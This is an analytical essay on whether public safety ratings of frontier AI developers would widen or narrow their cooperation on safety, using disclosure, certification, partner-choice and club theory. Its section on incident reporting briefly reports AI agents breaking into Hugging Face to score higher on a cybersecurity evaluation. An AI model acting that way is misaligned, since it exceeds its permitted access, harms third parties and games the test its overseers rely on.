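# Would public safety ratings of AI developers widen or narrow their cooperation on safety?

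## What is rated, what is shared, and the two answers

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. They compete for customers, researchers and investors, but they also face some of the same dangers. Criminals can use a model to write malicious software, a thief can copy a model and strip out its safeguards, and a system can act in ways its makers did not intend. Since 2024 several outside organisations have published grades of how well each company guards against such dangers. Because the grades are public, companies might use them to decide which rivals to work with on safety or which to exclude.

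### Ratings, tests, audits and certificates

A safety rating, or scorecard, is a grade, score or rank that an outside body publishes for a developer's safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel gives letter grades to nine companies, while *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the written safety policies of twelve. Raters look at the whole company, including whether it checks a model for dangerous abilities before release, who has the authority to stop a launch, and whether employees can safely report problems. They work mostly from public documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. It also has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure, so a low grade may mean only that a company publishes little about its safety work.

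A test of a model is much narrower. The tester might send one version of the model several hundred requests for help with a biological weapon and count the refusals. The result applies to that version and leaves out most of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) traces risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and company governance, and calls it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from one part. A model that refuses every dangerous request may run on servers that a competent thief could break into, and a model can do damage inside the company that built it even if it is never released to the public.

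Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI, they want auditors to have access that outsiders normally lack, such as to training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They also propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence the auditor's conclusions deserve, given the access and methods behind them. The levels do not grade the company, so an audit at a high level could still find that the company is reckless.

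Certification establishes whether a developer, or its audit, meets a stated standard, sometimes with several levels of pass. It does not rank companies that hold the same certificate.

Consent is probably the difference that matters most for cooperation. A company has to apply for a certificate and let an auditor in, but a rater can grade it without permission. If a company has no certificate, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed or never applied. An F is public, though the company can withhold information from the rater and then dismiss the grade as uninformed.

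### Four forms of shared safety work

Shared safety work is anything developers do together for safety. Most routinely, they exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. For example, a developer that finds a prompt that defeats its model's safeguards warns the others before criminals try the same prompt on their models. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange this kind of information. Such warnings are useful because a trick that works on one chatbot may well work on another, but the sender admits that its own safeguards failed. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive edge.

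Incident reporting between firms covers things that have gone wrong or nearly did. (The Frontier Model Forum reserves "incident reporting" for formal notices to a public authority; Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls disclosure between developers "incident sharing".) In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the break-in as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A frank account to rivals of how the agents got out would be an incident report. Rivals would want it because they run similar tests on similar agents. The company that writes it takes a larger risk than one that passes on a suspicious prompt, because an incident can have victims and a candid analysis of its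 causes can later be used in court. Each company would also rather receive such reports than send them.

A joint evaluation is a safety test that developers run on each other's models or run together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each applied their own internal tests to the other's public models. A rival's testers do not share the blind spots of the developer's own testers, and their findings are more credible, but they may also find something that embarrasses the developer. Felstead considers it a shortcoming that the 2025 exercise covered only released models, since tests before release could catch problems earlier, but notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer commercial plans from it.

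Common standards and coordinated slowdowns are the most far-reaching forms of cooperation, because the companies bind their future conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing the news site The Information, reports that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would be a joint safety body, meaning an organisation through which competing firms do shared safety work, with rules on who may join. A careful developer gains from a common standard because less careful rivals can no longer undercut it. The danger depends on who writes the standard. Some in the industry already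 worry that the new authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models openly. Its membership rules were still undecided in September.

A slowdown adds a problem that Axios likens to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does best if the others slow down while it carries on, so all carry on, even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a lone pause would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). A credible pause would need several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

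Competition law makes rivals even warier. Felstead thinks that American courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration, because they would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. A contract to pause development is riskier because it resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing the benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that the company does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

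### Two rival predictions

The argument that ratings would widen cooperation is that they make good conduct visible, which gives laggards a reason to improve and helps developers choose partners. Without that visibility, Brundage and colleagues argue, careful developers spend more on safety than careless ones that make the same claims. Improvement also looks feasible. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. This shows that companies could raise their scores by copying one another, but not that a poor score would make them want to. And since the scores concern written policies, a company could raise its score somewhat just by writing a better document. Ratings could also inform the choice of partners. A developer about to give a rival the details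 of an unpatched weakness wants to know whether the rival will handle them responsibly, and a published grade is easily obtained evidence about that.

The narrowing prediction is that the same grades keep companies out. Highly rated developers may exclude a low-rated one because they expect leaks or little in return, or because associating with it would hurt their reputations. A low-rated developer may also exclude itself, since joining would open its records to critics and might confirm what the grade suggested. Exclusion and self-exclusion look the same from outside, because either way the developer is missing from the list of members, but they need different remedies. Lowering the entry requirements helps a developer that others have refused, but not one that never wanted to join.

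Both predictions are consistent with highly rated developers working closely together, because developers that choose trustworthy partners also pass over others. The predictions differ on what low-rated developers do after the ratings are published. If ratings widen cooperation, these developers should change their practices, not just their paperwork, and then join. If ratings narrow it, they should disclose less and stay outside while the top group cooperates more closely. Both predictions could also be right for different companies, since a developer just below the bar has an achievable target, while one far below it may see no point in trying.

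### Three outcomes that can move apart

"More cooperation" can refer to how many developers take part, how much each contributes, or how safe the least safe developer is. A rating can improve one of these and worsen another.

Suppose five developers, A to E, belong to a voluntary exchange and each sends two useful warnings a year. E is the least safe. Its actual safety is 30 out of 100, and some of those points come from the warnings it receives. A rater then gives A, B, C and D good grades and gives E an F. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes.

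| What happens | Developers taking part | Warnings sent per year | Safety of the least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ratings | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| E leaves; the others trust each other more and send five each | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| E leaves, but repairs its own safeguards to earn a better grade; the others send five each | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| E stays for appearances; all five grow wary and send one each | 5 | 5 | 25 |

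Counting members would not reveal that the exchange has declined badly in the last case. Judged by the number of warnings, the two middle cases look equally good, although E ends up far more dangerous in one than in the other. Cooperation can even narrow while the worst developer gets safer.

Which outcome deserves the most weight depends on the danger. If a single stolen model or runaway system could hurt everyone, safety is a weakest-link problem. It depends on the least safe developer, and twenty warnings shared among four careful companies do little to make up for a fifth company that is reckless. If the danger is widespread ordinary fraud, the number of warnings may matter more. Brundage and colleagues see a similar tension in auditing: if only some developers take part, the responsible ones carry the burden and the public remains exposed to the industry's "weakest links".

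### Why there is no direct test

The ideal experiment would choose developers to rate by lottery, then compare how much the rated and unrated ones cooperate. Nobody has run it, and the small number of companies would make the evidence weak. Suppose a lottery picked four of nine developers for rating, and three of those four then joined a joint safety body, while only one of the five unrated companies did. Even if ratings had no effect, a result at least that favourable to them would arise by chance one time in six. The comparison would also be muddied because unrated companies would read their rivals' grades, and because cooperation takes at least two parties, so any change in a rated company's behaviour would affect its unrated partners.

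Grades depend on what developers do, so they aren't randomly assigned. A developer with a large safety staff is likely to earn a better grade and also has people to spare for joint work, so good grades and cooperation would go together even if no company ever looked at a rating. Part of the link may also come from how the grades are calculated. One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index concerns reporting serious incidents to governments and peers, so a company can earn credit for the cooperation that a researcher would want the grade to explain. Developers also face other pressures to cooperate at the same time. By 李's account, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, which is reason enough for them to talk, whatever their grades.

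Much of the cooperation is also hidden while it happens. In September 2026, an OpenAI executive disclosed that safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been running for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*), so a researcher who listed joint projects that August would have missed them. The three companies had also discussed a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. This secrecy could bias the record in either direction, since a low-rated company may have private arrangements too.

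The remaining evidence is indirect. Mathematical models can show when a rating should widen cooperation and when it should narrow it, given assumptions about what companies want and know. Laboratory experiments can assign reputations or access to information at random, which no rater of AI companies can do, but their subjects are usually individuals playing for small sums. Field studies of ratings in other sectors cover many more organisations, with real money at stake, but few of those organisations must trust a competitor with a secret. The histories of joint safety bodies in nuclear power, chemicals and banking more closely resemble the situation of AI developers in that respect, but each is a single case with its own regulators and disasters. The record of AI developers since 2024 covers the right companies, but it is short and much of it is not public.

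## Theory: when ratings raise quality and when firms withhold information

Economists have long studied sellers who know how good their product is and buyers who do not. A frontier developer similarly knows how carefully it tests and guards its models, while customers, regulators and rivals see mostly what it chooses to publish. The theory predicts when such a firm will reveal what it knows and when a rating will make it improve. Both matter for cooperation because much shared safety work consists of telling rivals things that reflect badly on the firm.

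### Why silence should not pay

Under the right conditions, firms reveal nearly everything even when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each proved a version of this result. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 100, developers are spread evenly along the scale, and each can prove its score at no cost. At first, outsiders assume that a silent developer is average, at 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Only developers between 0 and 50 then remain silent, and outsiders lower their estimate to 25. Now developers between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The estimate falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

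Grossman's example is a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers who see the label "at least six apples" assume the worst it allows, which is exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. This seller is a monopolist, so the pressure to disclose comes from sceptical buyers, not from competitors. Even an AI developer with no close rival would have to disclose if its audience were sceptical enough.

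A rater can supply that scepticism for an audience that lacks it. If it gives no points where a company publishes nothing or leaves a questionnaire blank, it applies Grossman's rule. The Future of Life Institute's trouble in telling poor practice from poor disclosure is then less damaging than it looks, because a careful developer can raise its grade by publishing more. This assumes that the developer loses little by publishing.

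### Where the argument breaks down

In their review of the theory and evidence, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind unravelling and warn that violating any of them could stop it. Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI developers.

The first reason firms withhold information is cost. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that when quality is evenly spread, firms stay out of an exact grading scheme if their quality is less than twice the cost of taking part. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and taking part costs a developer the equivalent of 15 points. Every developer below 30 then stays out, and outsiders value them all at 15, so a developer at 29 looks the same as one at 2. At a cost of 50, nobody takes part. For AI developers, the cost probably comes less from paperwork than from legal exposure and lost secrets,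 and it is likely to be highest for those with the worst incidents to describe.

Outsiders must also be able to check what developers tell them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. If nobody can check, a developer at 20 can claim 90 as easily as a developer at 90 can, so outsiders should ignore both claims. In Milgrom's version, the buyer must also be able to verify that the seller has reported everything it knows. An AI company can publish a test result, but it can hardly prove that it ran no other tests. Where quality can't be verified, Grossman proposes a warranty against some breakdown that everyone can observe. That might work for ordinary faults in AI products, but no developer could credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe.

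The argument also assumes that firms know their own quality. If one developer in ten has never measured its safety, and outsiders cannot tell which, developers that score below about 24 can withhold their results and pass as unmeasured. If half have never measured their safety, that threshold rises to about 41. Compulsory disclosure can also discourage firms from measuring their quality. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings. A developer could avoid testing for dangerous capabilities for the same reason.

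This problem is worst for incident reports. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may have hidden several, and others cannot tell which. Unravelling therefore gives developers a strong reason to publish good test results but very little reason to disclose failures to the public or to one another.

Whether a developer withholds information also depends on its audience. If 40% of the audience always assumes that a silent developer is average, developers scoring below about 29 make a better impression by saying nothing. The audience's limited attention matters too. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. A scorecard helps here because the rater chooses the facts.

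Finally, disclosure can hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who all had reason to hide the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful, because the news would reduce demand for every brand. AI developers would also all have reason to stay silent if frank reports of dangerous behaviour led to regulation of the whole industry. They could still warn one another privately, so they could cooperate closely while disclosing little to the public.

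Unravelling often fails in real markets, even where disclosure is cheap. Dranove and Jin report in their review that many American producers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the label until the law required it, and that the fattiest dressings then lost sales. In one class of American health insurers, only about half volunteered their quality scores. Among insurers that let an accrediting body score them, those that allowed publication did better on average, but some that refused scored higher than some that allowed it. Withholding information is therefore some evidence of low quality, but a developer that cooperated only with rivals that disclosed would exclude some careful ones.

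### What certifiers choose to reveal

A certifier paid by the firms it judges has reason to reveal little. In Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), a monopoly certifier does best to report only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. On the scale from 0 to 100, if the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25, which attracts the top half of firms and brings in 12.5 per firm in the market. If it instead reports only that a firm scored above 0, which tells buyers almost nothing, they value certified firms at 50 and uncertified ones at 0, so every firm will pay up to 50 for a certificate.

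Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but Dranove and Jin are less confident, because firms can also shop around for the most lenient certifier. A rater that takes no money from the firms doesn't need to win their business, but it may have other reasons to be lenient. Financial analysts, for example, tend to forecast company earnings too optimistically, and one explanation is that managers give friendly analysts better information. A rater that relies on AI developers for inside information could be lenient for the same reason.

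Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that even a certifier that wants only to inform the public may do better with vague grades. If certification costs a firm 15 and the certifier publishes exact scores, firms below 30 won't apply. If it instead gives a plain "pass" to firms between 15 and 30 and publishes exact scores only from 30 upwards, a firm at 16 will apply, because buyers will value its pass at 22.5. The average squared error in buyers' estimates falls by three quarters, since the extra participation outweighs the lost detail. This fits the practice in OECD countries, where only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did.

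Public scorecards don't need AI developers' consent, so they can include precise rankings. An auditor who needs access to training records may have to promise a less precise verdict to get it. Similarly, a joint safety body would probably attract more developers with middling scores if it published only a list of members, without their scores.

A ratings body might also keep failed applications secret, just as academic journals rarely name the papers they reject. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) argue in *Fear of Rejection?* that certifiers do this because applicants fear stigma, the loss a firm suffers when others read a rejection or a low grade as a sign of weakness. In their model, stigma can be self-fulfilling. If buyers suspect that holders of a second-tier certificate failed to get the first-tier one, every seller tries the first tier first, which makes the suspicion true. A more lenient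 safety body set up for low-rated developers could have the same problem.

When better firms get certified, the average quality of the uncertified firms falls. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that this can push some high-quality producers out of the market.

### Grade boundaries and effort

Certification gives firms more reason to improve, although in Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) quality remains below the level that full information would produce. How hard a firm tries depends on where the rating boundaries lie. Suppose one rater publishes only whether a developer has reached a pass mark of 70, which is worth $10 million to the developer, while another publishes exact scores, and each point is worth $1 million. In both cases, raising a score by *d* points costs $0.1 million × *d*², so each further point costs more than the last.

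| Starting score | Points gained with a pass mark of 70 | Points gained with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 61 | 9 | 5 |
| 68 | 2 | 5 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 |

The developer at 68 is the most likely to act, because it can win a $10 million prize for $0.4 million of work. The developer at 61 does the most work. The developer at 50 doesn't try, because it would have to spend $40 million, and the developer at 75 has no reason to do more. A single high bar is therefore a poor tool for a weakest-link problem. A second boundary at 55, if reaching it were worth as much, would give the developer at 50 a reason to improve.

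Coarse grades work differently when firms care only about beating one another. In a model of students who care about rank, the economists Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos found that coarse grades can make students study harder than exact scores do. A strong student who is sure to finish ahead can relax if the teacher publishes exact scores, but may have to work under letter grades to avoid sharing a B with weaker classmates. A developer that wants to be known as the safest in the industry might respond the same way.

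In practice, the weakest performers do not always give up. Dranove and Jin report that a public rating of India's largest pulp and paper plants led to large cuts in pollution at dirty plants but not at cleaner ones, and that low-quality American nursing homes improved relative to better ones after their ratings appeared. Some of this catching-up may be statistical, because an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Publishing ratings may also have little effect by itself. In one comparison of American states, laws that held schools accountable for results raised test scores, but publishing school report cards had no effect. Dranove and Jin see no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks.

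Raters must also decide whether to grade firms on their actions or on outcomes. *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu's study of the online marketplace eBay, notes that outcomes matter more to customers but depend partly on luck, which can discourage effort. Serious AI incidents are rare, so any grade based on them would depend mostly on luck. Hospital deaths are far more common, yet when the American government compared hospitals' death rates, it could identify only 3% of hospitals as clearly better or worse than the rest. Grading developers on reported incidents would also penalize them for reporting.

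### When effort follows the measure

A rating can raise the work it measures at the expense of the work it misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure one of a worker's tasks but not another. Their standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test results and who therefore neglects curiosity and creative thinking. When the employer can measure only the first task, and the worker does some of both, the best reward per unit of measured work is

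(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *R*).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal values of measured and unmeasured work, *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces, and *R* increases with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. Suppose each extra hour of measured work takes 0.8 hours from unmeasured work, and an hour of unmeasured work is worth 1.5 times as much as an hour of measured work. The numerator is then 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, so the employer should offer no reward for measured work, even if the measurement is perfect.

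Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rewarding team members' individual projects is dangerous when they divide their time between those projects and a joint one, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the joint one. This conclusion fits AI developers closely. A scorecard that grades each developer's own policies and tests, but gives no credit for privately helping rivals, rewards the individual projects. A security engineer may then spend the week on documents for the rater instead of writing a warning to a competitor.

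The analogy has limits, because a rater does not pay the developer's wages, and a developer can hire more engineers and receive warnings from the rivals it helps. The two kinds of work may also support each other, so that *k* is negative and a reward for one increases both. For example, a company that builds a security team to earn a better grade then has people who can write warnings. Displacement is most likely where the same few specialists must do both jobs.

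Dranove and Jin cite evidence of displacement in nursing homes, where quality fell on the measures that public ratings left out and hardly rose on the published ones. For AI, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that some kinds of safety research help a company's reputation more than others. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 concerned better use of human feedback, which helps keep chatbots from offending their users. None concerned the risks of several AI systems interacting. Reputation cannot explain the whole gap, because human feedback also makes the products more useful.

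The obvious fix is to give credit for cooperation, but a rater can see only some of it. Membership of a joint safety body is public, but the warnings members exchange are mostly secret. If the rater gives points for membership, a developer can earn them by joining and sending no warnings. If it counts warnings, members can send many trivial ones. It could ask the recipients how useful the warnings were, but people who expect to deal with each other again are reluctant to complain. Dranove and Jin note that fewer than 1% of eBay buyers' ratings of sellers were negative, which researchers attribute partly to politeness and partly to fear of retaliation.

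Safety ratings may also give developers a reason to withhold help from rivals. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* that eBay's "top rated seller" badge raised sales more in product categories where few other sellers had one. If a high safety grade works the same way, a developer that helps a rival earn one makes its own less valuable, and credit for cooperation would have to outweigh that loss.

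## Theory: how ratings change who works with whom

A rating can change cooperation even if no developer becomes safer, because it helps developers compare possible partners. Biologists and economists have studied how such comparisons determine who works with whom and who is left without a partner.

### Competing to be chosen

In *Biological Markets*, Noë and Hammerstein (1994) study partner choice, in which each party compares several possible partners, as traders do. Many other theories of cooperation start with two parties who meet by chance and worry that the other will cheat. Noë and Hammerstein illustrate the difference with an imaginary snake that guards a nest and a bird that wants to lay its own eggs there. The bird's tail shades the snake's eggs from the sun. Two of those eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. But growing the tail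 reduces the number of young the bird can raise, from six to five if the tail is short and to three if it is long.

If only one bird applies, it grows a short tail, because the snake does better with any bird than with none. If two birds apply for the one place, both grow long tails, because the snake will pick the bird with the longer tail. Each bird then has an even chance of raising six young, but growing a long tail takes away the equivalent of three, so on average it gains nothing. If both had grown short tails, each would have gained two, so competition for the place helps the snake but leaves the birds worse off.

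Safety ratings could put developers in the birds' position if they want a rival's warnings badly enough. Noë and Hammerstein find that competition reliably raises quality when applicants clearly outnumber places and choosers can compare offers easily. When comparison is hard, a market can get stuck with suppliers offering little and choosers accepting anything. A published grade makes comparison easier, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect ratings to raise standards. But it does not create a surplus of applicants. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a developer that needs to know about a new attack may have to learn about it from whoever has seen it. Female scorpionflies adapt to the same constraint by accepting any gift of prey when few males are offering, although they reject small gifts when many are.

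People also compete for partners by being generous, which biologists call competitive altruism. According to *The benefits of being seen to help others*, by Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, this requires that possible partners differ in ability or intentions, that they help others in public, and that observers choose partners accordingly. Since each person has to look more helpful than their rivals, generosity can escalate, and the most helpful people tend to end up with each other. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes a computer model in which reputations produced cycles of cooperation and betrayal when chance decided who met whom, but almost full cooperation when individuals could choose whom to help. Under random pairing, anyone who refuses to help a cheat looks unhelpful too, a problem they can avoid by helping someone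 more deserving when they have a choice of partners.

A safety grade is an imperfect substitute for this kind of reputation, because a good partner must be willing to help as well as able, and a rater sees little of the help that developers give one another in private. Noë and Hammerstein also leave cheating out of their model. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that the threat of switching partners can keep the current one honest. That threat is weak if there are few alternatives.

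Choosers sometimes prefer weaker applicants. Among ruffs, a kind of shorebird, males that hold a mating territory let some other males share it because the extra males attract females. Noë and Hammerstein suggest that the owners prefer visibly inferior males because they are less likely to take over. A leading AI developer might similarly share more with a struggling rival than with its closest competitor, whatever their safety grades.

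### When good partners choose each other

If every developer wants the best partner, the highly rated may choose one another, leaving the rest to work together. Economists call this assortative matching. In *A Theory of Marriage*, Becker (1974) worked out when to expect it. Good partners pair with each other if an improvement in one adds more to their joint output when the other is also good. If a good partner instead makes up for a bad one, good partners should pair with bad ones.

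Different forms of shared safety work can therefore produce different patterns. Suppose two developers have a safety level of 3, two have a level of 1, and the four form two pairs.

| Joint work | Value of a pair | Like with like | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret that either could leak | The lower of the two levels | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Finding a flaw that only one needs to spot | The higher of the two levels | 3 + 3 = 6 if mixed, so 3 + 1 = 4 here | 3 + 3 = 6 |
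| Sending warnings that are useful separately | The sum of the two levels | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

On these assumptions, ratings would lead careful developers to share details of unpatched weaknesses only with one another, but would give them no such reason to restrict joint testing. Becker makes an exception for earning power. He expects high earners to marry low earners, because one can then specialise in paid work and the other in the household. A developer that is good at security and one that is good at testing could similarly gain from working together, although a single overall grade would hide their different strengths.

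Becker assumes that partners can divide their gains however they like, so the pairs that form are those that produce the most in total. Rival developers may not have that freedom. Suppose a careful developer gains 5 from working with another careful one but only 2 from working with a careless one, while a careless developer gains 9 from a careful partner and 1 from a careless one. Two mixed pairs would produce 22 in total, compared with 12 for one careful pair and one careless pair. The careful developers still choose each other, because 5 is more than 2. A careless developer could persuade one of them to switch by giving it 4, perhaps in computing power, which would leave the careful partner with 6 and the careless one with 5. If competition law or commercial secrecy prevents such a deal, ratings could lead developers to pair with others like themselves even where mixed pairs would produce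 far larger total gains.

### Judged by the company they keep

A developer might also avoid a low-rated partner because of how the partnership would look. Podolny (1992), in *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition*, defines a producer's status as the degree to which the market believes its product is better than competitors' products. Status is only loosely linked to quality, but a high-status producer can make a product of a given quality at lower cost and may be able to charge more for it. New business relationships can put this advantage at risk because they change how others see the firm. Podolny and Phillips (1996), in *The Dynamics of Organizational Status*, argue that an organisation gains status from its own past performance and from the status of its affiliates. This would give a top-rated developer reason to hesitate before publishing a joint evaluation with a company graded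 F.

Ratings could strengthen or weaken a developer's fear of being judged by its partners. Outsiders judge a firm by its associates most when they have little other information, so a trusted rating might reduce their need to do so. But a rating also exposes a partner's weakness to people who would never have noticed it.

Firms accept some low-status connections. *Betrayal as Market Barrier* (Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, 2013) found that 14 of 19 elite Boston law firms did some family law, such as divorce and custody cases, even though it is low-status work. None of the 17 corporate firms among the 19 represented individuals in personal injury claims, although that work has somewhat higher status than family law. In interviews, corporate clients said they did not much mind if their lawyers handled divorces, but they saw personal injury work as disloyal because it meant siding with people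 who sue companies.

By analogy, a careful AI developer might lose little by helping a low-rated rival fix its safeguards. It could lose much more by publicly associating with a rival that was lobbying against safety rules, because employees and customers might doubt its own commitment to safety. A single letter grade does not distinguish well between a company that is behind on safety and one that is hostile to it.

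### Sharing a risk before the grade arrives

Public information can prevent an agreement that everyone would otherwise want. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after an early example in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971). In the usual illustration, health insurance, people are happy to pool the cost of illness when they don't know who will fall ill, but once a test identifies the sick, the healthy have no reason to join.

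Suppose exactly one of two developers will suffer a serious break-in next year, and neither knows which. The victim will lose $10 million if it copes alone, but only $4 million if the other lends it security staff, which costs the helper $2 million. Without a mutual-aid pact, each developer expects to lose $5 million. With one, each expects to lose $3 million, so both would sign. Now suppose that before they sign, a rater publishes a grade that shows which developer will be broken into. Under the pact, the stronger developer would spend $2 million and get nothing back, so it refuses to sign. The total loss rises from $6 million to $10 million.

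A less exact grade might do no harm. If it implies a 60% chance that the weaker developer will be the victim, the stronger one loses an average of $2.8 million with the pact and $4 million without it. The stronger developer would refuse the pact only if the weaker one's chance of being the victim were above 75%. A binding pact that both sign before the grade appears would still hold afterward. A voluntary exchange would not offer the same protection, because members can leave at any time.

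Payment could also preserve the aid, though not the insurance. After an exact grade, the weaker developer could pay $3 million for help that saves it $6 million. The total loss would again be $6 million, but the weaker developer would lose $7 million and the stronger one would gain $1 million.

But information can also help people protect themselves. *The Two Faces of Information* weighs this benefit against the damage to shared insurance and finds that either can be larger. In the example, if the weaker developer learned of its weakness from the grade and spent $2 million on repairs that cut its loss to $3 million, the total would be $5 million, less than under the pact. This requires the developer to learn something new from the grade, which is doubtful when the rater works mostly from the developer's own public documents. If the developer learns nothing new, the benefit has to come from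 public pressure.

Bank supervisors face a similar choice when they run stress tests, which estimate how well each bank would withstand a crisis. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, show that the best policy may be to publish everything, publish nothing, reveal only which banks fall below a cutoff, or follow a more complicated rule. In a 2015 version of the paper, they concluded that a supervisor should disclose nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times.

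A simplified example shows why. Suppose banks will share risks with a group only if they believe its average strength is at least 50. Four banks have strengths of 70, 60, 50 and 40 in normal times, and 60, 50, 40 and 10 in bad times.

| What the supervisor publishes | Banks sharing risks in normal times | Banks sharing risks in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Only the name of the weakest | 3 | 3 |
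| Every bank's exact strength | 3 | 2 |

In normal times the banks' average is 55, so they all share risks if the supervisor discloses nothing. In bad times the average is 40, and no bank will share risks until the supervisor identifies the weakest one. The other three then average exactly 50, which is just enough for them to share risks with each other. If the supervisor published exact results, the bank at 40 would be excluded too.

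The same reasoning suggests that safety ratings would help most where mistrust has already stopped developers from cooperating, and do most harm where developers cooperate without looking closely at each other. A bank supervisor can choose how much to reveal, but nobody has that control over AI ratings, because several organisations publish them independently.

### Joint safety bodies as clubs

Economists would call a joint safety body a club because it provides something that many members can use at once but outsiders can't have. A warning about a new attack is an example, since one developer can use it without leaving less for the others.

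Potoski and Prakash (2003) apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. A company could reduce its pollution alone, but if it does so as a member of a respected programme, it also benefits from the programme's reputation. One example is ISO 14001, sponsored by the International Organization for Standardization. They explain that members of a successful club accept the costs of its standards because the club's "brand name" is worth more to them than those costs.

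Coglianese and Nash write in *Government Clubs* that all such clubs must attract members while upholding standards, and the public benefit depends on both. For a joint safety body, much of this tension depends on the admission bar, the lowest safety level at which existing members accept a new one. A high bar gives the body a good reputation but few members, while a low bar invites adverse selection, because the developers that most need a good reputation are the most eager to join.

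Suppose five firms that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 for safety can join a club to cooperate on safety. Outsiders judge members by the club's average and everyone else by their own score, and each member also gets practical benefits worth 25 points. If all five join, the average is 50, so membership is worth 75 to each. The firm at 90 does better alone and leaves. The average falls to 40, which makes membership worth 65, and the firm at 70 leaves too. The three least safe firms remain, with an average of 30.

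Public ratings of individual members would stop this process. The firm at 10 could no longer benefit from the reputation of the firm at 90, so the firm at 90 would have less reason to leave. But membership would also do less for a firm's reputation, so the club would have to attract members by offering practical benefits, such as warnings they could not get elsewhere.

An admission bar also needs enforcement. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares more than 400 programmes, finds that weak monitoring lets members shirk their obligations even when the standards are strict. A safety body would therefore need to check members after they join.

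### Five labs and an admission bar

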